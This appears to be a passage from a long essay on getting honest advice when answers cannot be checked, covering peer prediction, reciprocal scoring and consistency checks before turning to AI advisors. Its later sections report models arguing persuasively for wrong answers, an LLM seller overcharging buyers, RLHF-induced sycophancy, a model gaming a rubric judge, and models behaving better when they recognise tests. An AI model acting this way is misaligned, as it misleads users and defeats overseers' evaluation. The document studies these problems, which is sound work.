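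| What the receiver learns later | Competent experts | Incompetent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always guess | Always guess |
| The answer | Always guess | Always guess |
| Whether the question was answerable | Always admit it | Admit it 80% of the time |
| Both | Always admit it | Always admit it |

The experts' slight concern for the decision matters in the third row. Without it, those who know the answer have no reason to reveal it, because the check doesn't show whether they were right. Incompetent experts guess more often if more questions are answerable. When the receiver learns both things, everyone still admits ignorance if at most 45 per cent of questions are answerable. Competent experts admit it in either case.

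Other experts can often judge whether a question is answerable without answering it themselves. Backus and Little compare this to peer review, and suggest that organisations with difficult questions should have experts manage other experts instead of judging them by results. This check is useful even when the answer will never be known, but it catches only false confidence. A broker who knows the answer and slants it passes, because the question was answerable. The reviewers also need to know what a competent expert could have known, and they may have their own reputations to protect.

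### Comparing advisors with one another

When nobody can check the answer or the question, receivers can still ask several advisors and compare what they say. The simplest reward, paying advisors who agree, can lead them to misreport their evidence when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that 90 per cent of funds are sound, and that two analysts independently examine a fund, each with an 80 per cent chance of reaching the right verdict. If one analyst's evidence points to "unsound", there is still a 69 per cent chance that the fund is sound and a 62 per cent chance that the other analyst's evidence points to "sound", so she will report "sound" if she wants to agree.

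Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) solved this in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which introduced the name *peer prediction*. The organiser, who knows the probabilities, uses each analyst's report to forecast what the other will report. If an analyst reports "unsound", the forecast is that the other will say "sound" with probability 62 per cent. If she reports "sound", that probability is 78 per cent. The organiser then pays her for the accuracy of this forecast under a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives a forecaster the highest expected reward for reporting her true belief.

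One such rule pays 100 points minus 100 times the squared error. If the other analyst is honest, an analyst with evidence of "unsound" expects 76.3 points from reporting "unsound" and 73.5 from reporting "sound". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, though by a narrow margin. If slanting the report would gain her one unit of payoff, each point must be worth at least 0.35 units to keep her honest.

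Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, removed the need for the organiser to know the probabilities. He asked each person for an answer and a forecast of how others would answer, then rewarded answers that proved more common than forecast. This works because people who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do. With many analysts, one whose evidence points to "unsound" expects 38 per cent of the others to have the same evidence, but expects their average forecast of that share to be only 28 per cent. She therefore expects "unsound" to be more common than forecast and has reason to report it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that the guarantee requires infinitely many participants, though later versions of the method work with a few.

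All these methods have equilibria other than honest reporting. Under Miller and colleagues' method, if both analysts report "sound" for every fund without looking at any, each earns 95 points, compared with an average of 81 if both are honest. Neither analyst can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

Later mechanisms penalise such blanket agreement by paying analysts according to how often they agree on the same fund minus how often they agree on different funds. Analysts who always say "sound" agree completely in both cases and earn nothing. Honest analysts agree 68 per cent of the time on the same fund and 61.5 per cent on different funds, so they earn 6.5 points.

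Gao and colleagues show that this is still not enough if advisors can see something irrelevant about each question. Suppose the analysts say "sound" whenever the fund's name begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, and half of the names do. They always agree on the same fund and agree half the time on different ones, which earns them 50 points each. A mechanism that uses only the reports can't distinguish agreement about funds from agreement about names. Gao and colleagues prove that no mechanism of this general kind, where the organiser doesn't know the probabilities, can guarantee that honesty is the most rewarding equilibrium for everyone. When examining the question properly takes effort, there is always a setting in which everyone would prefer to coordinate on the signal that takes little effort to observe.

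A shared interest can align advisors' advice as well as a conspiracy could. Two brokers who both earn commission on the same fund will praise it independently, and comparing their advice will make both look reliable.

### When spot checks work better alone

Spot checks reward accuracy, and peer prediction compares the unchecked answers with little effort. Gao and colleagues show that combining the two can require more checks than using spot checks alone.

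Their running example is students who grade one another's essays. Suppose half of the essays are good, a student who reads an essay judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a teaching assistant does so 90 per cent of the time. Reading an essay takes effort that the student values at 3 points. For each essay that the assistant also grades, the student earns points for agreeing with the assistant, minus the points expected from agreeing by chance. This averages 24 points for a student who reads the essay and none for one who guesses. If the student gets a fixed number of points for every other essay, reading is worthwhile whatever the other students do, as long as the assistant checks at least 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5 per cent, of the essays.

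Now suppose the unchecked essays earn points for agreement with other students. Honest students earn 18 points per unchecked essay, and students who coordinate on the title earn 50. Honest grading is then better for the students only if the assistant checks at least 62.5 per cent of essays. Peer prediction makes things worse here because it rewards students for staying in the lazy equilibrium, and the checks have to outweigh that reward. Gao and colleagues prove that, for every applicable mechanism they knew of, spot checks alone never need a higher checking rate than spot checks combined with peer prediction.

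The standard for peer prediction in this result is demanding, because honesty must be the best equilibrium for everyone. If each student could trust the others to be honest, peer prediction would sustain honesty in this example without any checks. The experiments that Gao and colleagues cite had mixed results on whether people find the honest equilibrium. Participants reported truthfully in some and colluded on uninformative answers in another. Gao and colleagues had already used spot checks with flat payments in a large class over three years, and report that the system worked well.

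*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a common scale for such comparisons. A mechanism scores 1 if it does as well as checking every task against the truth, and 0 if it does no better than checking none. So peer prediction may still be worthwhile when an expert check costs much more than several ordinary opinions.

The two methods can also work in sequence. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and others that arranges students in layers. Assistants check the top layer, and the organiser compares each lower layer with the one above it. Honesty is then the only equilibrium if the top layer has enough reason to be honest and every student knows which layer they are in. A student in the second layer knows that the first is honest, so agreeing with it means being honest too, and the same reasoning applies to each layer below.

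### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models because the usual ways of evaluating a strong model rely on a weaker judge, which the strong model can deceive. Two models, the source and the target, answer a question independently. A third, the expert, predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The more the source's answer improves that prediction, the higher the source scores. A vague or made-up answer should help the expert little, so the method can score answers without anyone knowing the correct one.

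In the paper's experiments, a language model judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction performed well when the size difference was large, including differences of more than 100 times. If this generalises, a small trusted model could help evaluate a much larger one by predicting answers, even when it couldn't produce them itself.

Gao and colleagues' objection would still apply if the models had something other than the truth in common. Models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes, and each model's mistakes would then help the expert predict the others'. Models trained on this score might also learn a shortcut similar to grading by title.

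### Questions nobody can answer

Some questions can't be settled even in principle, such as how many people would have died under a policy that the government never adopted. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use other forecasters' judgement as a substitute for the answer. They divide skilled forecasters into two independent teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

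A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully has reason to do the same, because her best guess about the truth is also her best guess about their conclusion. But if she expects them to give a lazy answer, she has reason to give the same one. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and each is an equilibrium.

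Karger and colleagues propose including a forecaster who always works hard. If the others know this, they must also work hard to match her. The argument doesn't carry over well to the two-team version they recommend, because one conscientious person among 50 hardly affects the median. If everybody else on both teams were lazy, the lazy forecast would still win. The method therefore needs most members of each team to be conscientious, and Karger and colleagues try to ensure this by recruiting people with strong records on questions whose answers became known. Such a record is good evidence of skill, but a forecaster with an interest in the policy could answer honestly when the truth will come out and slant her other forecasts.

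The scoring rule can also discourage forecasters from using what they know. A forecaster who has read an article in a language few others understand does better to ignore it if she thinks the other team has missed it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams seldom miss things. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

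Two studies tested reciprocal scoring. The first randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to a proper scoring rule that used the real outcomes, or to a control group with no reward for accuracy. Forecasts under the two scoring methods were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference, and more accurate than the control group's.

In the second study, two teams of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, estimated the effects of 13 United States government policies on deaths from COVID-19. They forecast deaths without each policy and with its immediate adoption, and the difference was the policy's estimated effect. Asking about deaths "if the government introduces a mask mandate" would not have isolated the mandate's effect, because governments tend to introduce mandates when many people are dying. The two teams' estimates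 converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the resulting ranking of policies holds up well in hindsight.

The first study supports the method more strongly, because the researchers could compare the forecasts with the truth. In the second, the scoring rule rewarded the teams for converging, so they would also have converged if they had shared the same mistaken belief. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity, where forecasts will take even longer to check against the truth.

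### Answers that must fit together

A receiver with only one advisor can compare the advisor's answers with one another. If the advisor says that a share is 70 per cent likely to rise and, when asked differently, 50 per cent likely not to, the receiver can tell immediately that at least one answer is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They wrote sets of related questions based on ten rules that any coherent forecaster's answers must obey. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and the probability of two events together must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

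The study measures how badly a set of answers breaks a rule by treating the forecaster as a market maker who offers bets at its stated probabilities, then calculating the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistency. If the forecaster gives 50 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, which the study uses as its threshold for failure. If it gives 60 per cent to both, the profit is about 0.04.

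Paleka and colleagues used questions whose outcomes they already knew to test forecasters built on eight language models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, which they describe as one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the consistency test for an event and its opposite on 58 per cent of the question sets from forecasting websites. It failed the test for two questions that differed only in wording 56 per cent of the time.

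They then compared inconsistency with inaccuracy, which they measured by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. The average guaranteed profit had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions from news articles, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two rules for conditional probabilities did best. The rule for pairs of events had a correlation of 0.92 on the first set of questions and 0.71 on the second, and the rule for sets of three had 0.78 and 0.75. Others were poor predictors of accuracy. The rule for an event and its opposite had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set but −0.36 on the second, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

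Part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general test of college-level knowledge correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore seems to add some information about forecasting ability, though the study covers few models and excludes any that did worse than always answering 50 per cent.

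The correlation between consistency and accuracy may not hold if somebody starts to reward consistency. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. The adjustment made it more consistent on the rules they had used, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass seven of the ten tests by answering 50 per cent to every question.

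Consistency checks have a deeper problem with an advisor who slants his advice, because they test his answers against each other and never against the world. Suppose a broker privately thinks that a fund has a 40 per cent chance of beating the market over thirty years. He also thinks that a fund that good beats the market in 70 per cent of years, and any other fund in 45 per cent. So he thinks it has a 55 per cent chance of beating the market next year. If he claims an 80 per cent chance over thirty years but still says 55 per cent for next year, his answers contradict each other, because the first implies 65 per cent for next year. He can remove the contradiction by saying 65 per cent. His answers are then consistent, though he believes neither forecast.

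However, next year's result will come out soon. If he gives such forecasts for many funds, receivers will notice that those he rates at 65 per cent succeed only 55 per cent of the time. Consistency can thus extend the reach of feedback, because a broker who slants an answer that nobody can check yet must also slant a related answer that receivers can check. But he can avoid this by keeping the honest 55 per cent for next year, claiming 80 per cent over thirty years, and saying that good funds beat the market in only 57.5 per cent of years. These three answers are consistent, and the only one that receivers can check soon is true.

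## AI advice that users and trainers cannot check

The broker's three consistent forecasts would satisfy a client who checked only next year's result. Many people who take advice from AI systems check even less. The companies that train these systems have a similar problem, because they usually judge an answer before anyone knows the results of following it.

### How users check legal advice

For *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected posts from January 2023 to January 2026 on six Reddit forums, three about law and three about AI tools. They kept 153 first-person accounts of using AI on a real legal problem. ChatGPT appears in 90 per cent of these accounts, and in 77 per cent the user had an AI system draft a document, such as a letter to a landlord or a court filing.

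Only 17.3 per cent of the accounts mention an independent check, such as asking a second model, reading an authoritative source or consulting a professional. In 19.6 per cent, the user posted the advice for other Reddit users to assess while there was still time to change course. At least about 63 per cent of the accounts mention neither. This probably overstates the share of users who relied on unchecked advice, because some may have checked without saying so.

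The checks were often weak. Fifteen users compared the answers of several models, which has the same drawback as peer prediction if the models make the same mistakes. Some asked other Reddit users, but about 95 per cent of all human replies came from the forums about AI tools, where only 11 per cent of replies discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 66 per cent in the legal forums.

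Users also could not always judge the advice by the outcome of a dispute. One landlord waived a fee a few minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the relevant law, but the letter might have worked just as well if the law had been on the landlord's side. A weak legal argument in a well-written letter is much harder to notice than an error that is easy to look up. Users did discover errors of the latter kind. A lawyer reported that GPT-4 had invented nine of the ten cases cited in a motion, and another user nearly failed to serve papers on a defendant because the model had made up a court address.

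### Trust in assistants that are always wrong

Reddit posts can't show how users would have behaved with better feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by varying the quality of the advice and whether people found out how good it was.

Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, one at a time, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for and to be as persuasive as it could. Depending on the participant, the assistant was always right on the first four questions, always wrong or, in the first two experiments, right half the time.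 On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

The first experiment had 123 students, who learned after each conversation whether their final answer was right and what the correct answer was. The second had 128 students, who got no feedback. In both, the last question was one the student was unsure about. The third experiment had 420 students and assigned feedback at random. Its last question was harder for the assistant because it was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer.

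The table shows the share of participants who chose the assistant's answer to the last question.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The ten-point gap in the last row is not statistically significant, and it favours the assistant that had always been wrong.

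With feedback, participants adjusted in the right direction but not by enough. Suppose a participant in the first experiment began by thinking every accuracy rate equally likely for the assistant. After it got four out of four answers wrong, Bayes' rule would put its chance of being right next time at one in six. If he was 60 per cent sure of his own answer and the assistant disagreed, he should then have become about 88 per cent sure. Yet 61 per cent of participants adopted the assistant's answer. The calculation ignores the assistant's arguments, which presumably account for much of the difference.

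Participants also could not tell honest mistakes from deliberate ones. Some had received feedback on an assistant that was always wrong because the researchers had told it to argue for wrong answers. On average, they rated the likelihood that it had made errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. Telling the two apart is like telling a broker who slants advice from an honest but less able one, and four answers are far too few to do it.

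People without feedback could still partly tell good advice from bad. On the earlier questions in the second experiment, most of which they had answered confidently, when an assistant disagreed with them they accepted its answer 83 per cent of the time if it was always right and 53 per cent if it was always wrong. So they often noticed that something was wrong with a particular answer, but this didn't make them more suspicious of the next one. In the theory's terms, they judged the advice without updating the advisor's reputation.

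Trust generally started high and fell only when feedback revealed mistakes, so people whose assistant had been reliable went on trusting it when its advice turned bad. In the first experiment, 24 participants had an assistant that gave four right answers in a row and then argued for a wrong one, which 96 per cent of them accepted. An advisor like Sobel's enemy, who tells the truth until a question is worth lying about, would need only a short run of honest answers before such receivers believed a lie.

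The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and everyone received feedback. A model that had been right on all four earlier questions persuaded 90 per cent of participants on the last one, compared with 55 per cent for a model that had been right on half. For human advisors the figures were 51 and 45 per cent. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may think past conduct predicts future conduct better for a model than for a human. They also suggest that the human advisors may have lacked the knowledge to explain even the right answers convincingly.

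These experiments last for five short conversations about low-stakes puzzles, and participants weren't allowed to look anything up. Someone making an important decision might check more. Five answers are also a very short record, though without feedback receivers couldn't learn any more from a longer one.

### When trust changes without evidence

People who never learn whether an advisor was right can still change how much they rely on it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI system, without ever finding out whether they or the system had been right. One group got advice on every decision. For the other, the system stayed silent on a random selection of decisions, with an explanation that it advised selectively.

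The advice was always sound and of the same quality in both groups, but participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of it as the decisions went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the system's view against their own. Occasional silence reduced that effort and made these participants more receptive, but it tended to make people who were less confident in their expertise less receptive. The silences were random and carried no information about which questions were difficult, so people were responding to what they believed the silences meant.

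Advice can also lead receivers to gather less evidence themselves. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a decision maker who hears AI advice, decides how much more information to pay for, and then acts. They prove that when a question has only two possible answers, AI advice never makes the final decision worse on average, however costly information is. With three possible answers, AI advice can make the decision worse on average, even when the advice is accurate and the decision maker understands it perfectly.

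A simplified version of their medical example shows how. Of every 100 patients, 30 have a mild condition, 10 have a severe one, and 60 have a condition that treatment would make worse. Treatment has a benefit of 1 for a mild case and 3 for a severe case, and does harm of 3 to the others. A test identifies the condition, and each test takes the doctor time and effort equivalent to 0.5. Without AI, she tests everyone, because treating only the 40 patients it would help gives an average benefit of 0.6 per patient, which exceeds the 0.5 in effort.

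Now suppose that an AI system correctly identifies the severe cases, and the doctor treats them immediately. Only a third of the remaining patients would benefit from treatment, by 1 each, so testing one of them is worth 0.33, which is now less than the test costs. She leaves them all untreated, and the average benefit across all patients falls to 0.3. The doctor is better off because she has saved the cost of testing, but the 30 patients with the mild condition go without treatment.

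Chen and colleagues' result suggests a further problem for reputations, although they don't study repeated advice. The tests the doctor stops ordering would also have shown whether the system was right about the remaining patients. If users respond to AI advice by doing less of their own research, they lose some of the feedback they might have used to judge the advice.

### Language models as sellers of expertise

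The advisor had no stake in the outcome in either the Reddit accounts or the trust experiments. Erlei gave the advisor a stake by making Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a seller in Dulleck and colleagues' credence goods market. Sellers had no reputation to protect because they played only one round.

Erlei changed the model's behaviour by changing one line of its instructions. In a market without protective rules, a model told to maximise its own payoff gave every buyer the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. With no stated objective, it still cheated often. When told to care about fairness, or about the total payoff of both sides, it mostly provided the right treatment. Where buyers could verify the treatment, the model told to maximise its own payoff still gave them the cheap one but could charge only the lower price. Under a liability rule, it solved every buyer's problem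 but still overcharged. In the same market, about 30 per cent of human sellers intended to cheat at least one buyer.

Human buyers seemed to anticipate this. With no rules to protect them, 66 per cent bought from human sellers, but only 44 to 50 per cent bought from the model, depending on what data it had been given. With a liability rule, 77 or 78 per cent bought from either. As in the original experiment, liability made up for what buyers couldn't observe.

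In a further version, human sellers could let the model set prices and choose treatments for them, and most did. When they could also choose the model's objective, a small majority picked one that took account of the buyer. The effect of this choice depended on whether buyers could see it. Without protective rules, the results were:

| | Objective hidden from buyers | Objective shown to buyers |
|---|---|---|
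| **Share of buyers who bought** | 66% | 80% |
| **Share who chose a model told to maximise the seller's payoff** | 53% | 11% |
| **Share of possible income achieved** | 52% | 74% |
| **Average buyer's income** | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Models with selfish instructions attracted buyers with lower prices when these instructions were hidden, but buyers went elsewhere once they could read the instructions. The theory of reputation assumes that receivers can infer a type only from conduct, but part of an AI system's type is written down, and someone could publish it.

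The experimenters guaranteed that the model followed the published objective. Outside the laboratory, a company could publish one objective and use another, so buyers would need an inspector to check. Buyers would also have to read the objective carefully. Under a liability rule, the model that maximised total payoff overcharged buyers 92 per cent of the time, since overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total.

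### Ratings given before the consequences

Training may produce slanted advice even though most AI companies don't tell their models to cheat users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these preferences, and training then adjusts the AI model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters usually see only the answer, not the results of following it, so advice scores well if it looks good at the time.

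A small preference among raters can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out the two usual ways of applying a learned reward. One adjusts the model towards higher scores while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. If the reward model has the usual logistic form, the result resembles Bayes' rule:

new odds of an answer = old odds × (odds that raters prefer it)^(1/β)

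Here β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model originally gives a cautious and accurate answer 90 per cent of the time and a reassuring but wrong one 10 per cent, and raters prefer the reassuring one 60 per cent of the time. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the reassuring answer by 1.5, the ratio of 60 to 40, and its share rises from 10 to 14 per cent. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the share rises to 86 per cent.

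The other method leaves the model unchanged but draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With 16 draws, there is an 81 per cent chance that at least one is the reassuring answer, which is then chosen. So under either method, a mild bias in the ratings leads to habitual reassurance, although nobody intended it. Gentzkow and Shapiro found the same incentive in news organisations, but here the selection happens in training and the model need not want to please anyone.

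The ratings may also be less reliable than the method assumes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which did not report in their methods sections how often raters agreed. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that raters who know less than the model may mark down a correct answer they can't follow or reward a wrong one that looks convincing.

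Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave early experimental evidence of the second error. After training on an imperfect reward, their models became better at persuading human evaluators of wrong answers. For comparison, they also trained with a perfect reward, which the model earned only if it answered a reading question correctly or wrote a program that passed every test. Its answers became correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly and in some cases fell. On the reading questions, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the reward had not encouraged the model to explain itself well.

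This second result weakens the hope that users will choose the more honest system. A company that trained only for correctness might produce a better advisor that its customers liked less. Wen and colleagues tested particular tasks with models that are now old, but with newer models the mechanism still depends on what raters can see.

### Ratings given after simulated consequences

One remedy for ratings that come too early is to collect them later. For pension advice, waiting for real results would take thirty years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, instead show evaluators a simulated account of what happened to the person who followed the advice before asking them to rate that advice.

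Liang and colleagues compared training on hindsight with ordinary training on immediate feedback in three simulated consultancy tasks, and also ran experiments with people. Models trained on hindsight gave significantly more useful advice, and users remained highly satisfied. The researchers also found some evidence that the improvement carried over to tasks the model had not trained on.

The simulation can change the direction of training without being perfect. In the earlier example, raters prefer the reassuring answer 60 per cent of the time. If only 10 per cent still prefer it after seeing that it was wrong, and the simulation exposes the error with probability d, the reassuring answer wins 60 − 50d per cent of comparisons. It wins fewer than half once the simulation exposes more than one error in five.

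That calculation assumes that the simulation sometimes exposes the error and never blames the accurate answer. Both assumptions depend on what the simulator knows. If it makes the same factual error as the model, it will describe the bad advice turning out well, and raters will reward the mistake more confidently than before. Hindsight simulation seems best suited to advice that is wrong in ways a simulator can work out, such as recommending a product that lacks a feature the buyer asked for, and less useful for questions where nobody knows what would happen. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages.

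Later work has found the same weakness when a model, instead of a person, gives the ratings. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model judge scored answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer must contain. During training, one of the trained models increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for, and the judge could give these answers high scores. Scores fell when a judge regraded the suspect answers with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion. Removing credit for missing or empty quotations lowered them only a little further.

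Researchers have also begun to test the reward itself, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys these tests. One of them, RM-Bench, rewrites the same answer in different styles to see whether a reward model gives higher scores for length or formatting. Such a test can detect an unwanted preference, but it needs pairs of answers whose quality the testers already know, and no such pairs exist for advice that nobody can check.

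### From checked to unchecked questions

Trainers and users can check some of what AI systems produce, such as computer programs and answers to mathematics problems. Success on these tasks supports conclusions about answers they cannot check only if the system behaves the same way on both. A system that is honest only when its answers can be checked does not meet this condition.

An AI system could be selective without any plan to deceive. Training rewards answers for being correct when someone can check them, and often for seeming good when nobody can. A system trained in both ways might well learn to give correct answers in mathematics but career advice that is merely convincing. This is an inference from how the training works, and the studies above don't test it directly.

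The problem is worse if a system can tell when someone is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, reported that models sometimes recognise a test and are less likely to misbehave covertly when they do. The earlier figures for checked answers give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a system slants one answer in ten when it doesn't recognise a test and none when it does. If it never recognises tests, receivers need about 270 checked answers to reach odds of 99 to 1. If it recognises half of them, it slants 5 per cent of its test answers, and receivers need about 1,000. If it recognises nine in ten, they need about 23,000.

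Mathematics is an unusual case because readers can verify some AI output without knowing how reliable the model is. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

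The checked manuscripts are weaker evidence about the unchecked ones than one might expect. A proof with a false step fails the computer's check, so every proof that passes is correct, however often the model makes mistakes. To judge the unchecked manuscripts, readers would want to know how often trying to translate a finished argument into Lean exposed a mistake. Even then, that rate would be a fair guide only if the arguments to formalise had been chosen at random, because those that are easy to formalise may also be easier to get right.

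Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person must still confirm that the statement matches the manuscript's claim in words, which is usually far less work than checking the whole proof. Legal and medical advice have no comparable formal language, and most of the difficulty lies in facts about the world that no proof could supply.

### Making hard answers easier to judge

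When an answer can't come with a proof that it is correct, researchers try to make it easier for a weaker judge to evaluate. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of how people can reliably supervise a model more capable than themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed one well-known approach, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers in front of a judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending it.

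Debate can reduce a long argument to a single question the judge can answer. Suppose one system presents an argument of 1,000 steps, and its opponent disputes one of them. The opponent identifies which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge needs to check only one step. If both systems can predict this, neither gains by presenting a false argument.

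Debate depends on the opponent being able to find the false step in an argument. A dishonest debater may build an argument so tangled that its opponent can tell the conclusion is wrong but not where the mistake lies. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem with a form of debate in which an honest debater can win using roughly as much computation as its opponent. The guarantee is a mathematical result about idealised debaters and judges, and it requires certain stability assumptions about the argument.

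Experiments by Jones and colleagues give some reason for caution about human judges. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's earlier record could not have influenced the result, and compared arguments for true and false answers. The truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points among participants who were 90 per cent confident at the start, but only about one point among those who were 50 per cent confident. Debate is meant for questions on which the judge has little idea of the answer, and the truth seemed to help least on those questions.

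However, each of those participants heard only one side, and an opponent might have pointed out what they missed. Models that argued for a false answer made at least one false statement in 94 per cent of conversations, compared with 7 per cent when they argued for a true one. If a reliable fact-checker found a false statement in a single conversation, the odds that the answer was false would therefore rise by a factor of about 13.

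That figure comes from models that had no reason to avoid false statements. In a debate, or under a fact-checker, a model trained to win would have an incentive to mislead with true statements instead. When models argued for a false answer, they made misleading statements in 68 per cent of conversations, nearly always alongside outright falsehoods. Misleading statements are harder to police, since the researchers who labelled the conversations agreed much less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they labelled. Misleading statements and flattery were both associated with greater success, though the study can't establish that either caused it.

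### Where the reputation model fits badly

The theory of reputation describes an advisor who stays the same, gives advice to one receiver at a time, and chooses whether to be honest. AI systems differ on each point.

Companies replace their models often, so the model behind a familiar name may not be the one that earned its reputation. Evidence about the old model then counts for less, as with other replaced types. Jones and colleagues had to use GPT-5 in their fourth experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. On comparable questions, GPT-5 flattered participants in 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5. But when it argued for a false answer, it made misleading statements 84 per cent of the time, up from 66 per cent. It never conceded that its assigned answer was wrong, whereas GPT-4.5 did so in 4.6 per cent of conversations in which it argued for a false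 one. A user who had learned to judge GPT-4.5 by its flattery or concessions would have had to learn again with GPT-5.

A user who checks one answer a day would need about nine months to recognise an advisor that slants a tenth of its answers, and a company may well replace the model before then. Users could recognise slant much sooner by pooling their checks. Jones and colleagues cite a figure of more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If one in 100,000 of them reported a single checked answer each week, there would be 7,000 reports a week. At that rate, it would take a little over three weeks to recognise even a model that slants 1 per cent of its answers, compared with 63 years for a single user checking one answer a day.

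Users mostly see only their own conversations. Pooling their reports would provide less information than the same number of independent observations. If thousands of people ask the same question and get the same wrong answer, their reports amount to roughly one observation about the model. People would also report mainly the kinds of advice they can check, so pooling would not reduce uncertainty about the rest.

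The last difference matters most for the theorems. A strategic advisor weighs the gain from slanting its advice against the later damage to its reputation, but a trained model doesn't necessarily do so. Its tendency to slant may be a by-product of ratings its developers gave before anyone used it, and that tendency doesn't respond to its reputation unless they retrain it. The proof that a false reputation must eventually fade relies on the advisor exploiting receivers once they trust it, which a trained model may not do.

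The earlier calculation about checked answers probably fits an AI model that nobody updates better than it fits a human advisor. It assumed that the advisor slants answers at a constant rate, which such a model might do but a strategic advisor wouldn't. With informative feedback, receivers would learn that rate whether or not the model had any incentives.

The incentives belong to the company, which chooses the training data, the ratings and the instructions. The company can lose customers and weighs the future against the present, so it fits the role of the long-lived strategic advisor better than the model does. In the theory, the advisor always knows whether it has slanted its advice, and only the receiver is in doubt. But a company may not know how its model behaves on questions that neither the company nor its users can check.

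The word "type" is also harder to apply. Erlei's sellers were all the same model, and one line of instructions determined whether they cheated. A business that builds a service on a model can write such a line without telling its users, and can change it between questions. Two people who consult the same model through different services may therefore be dealing with different types, and users could learn little about one service from the other's good record.
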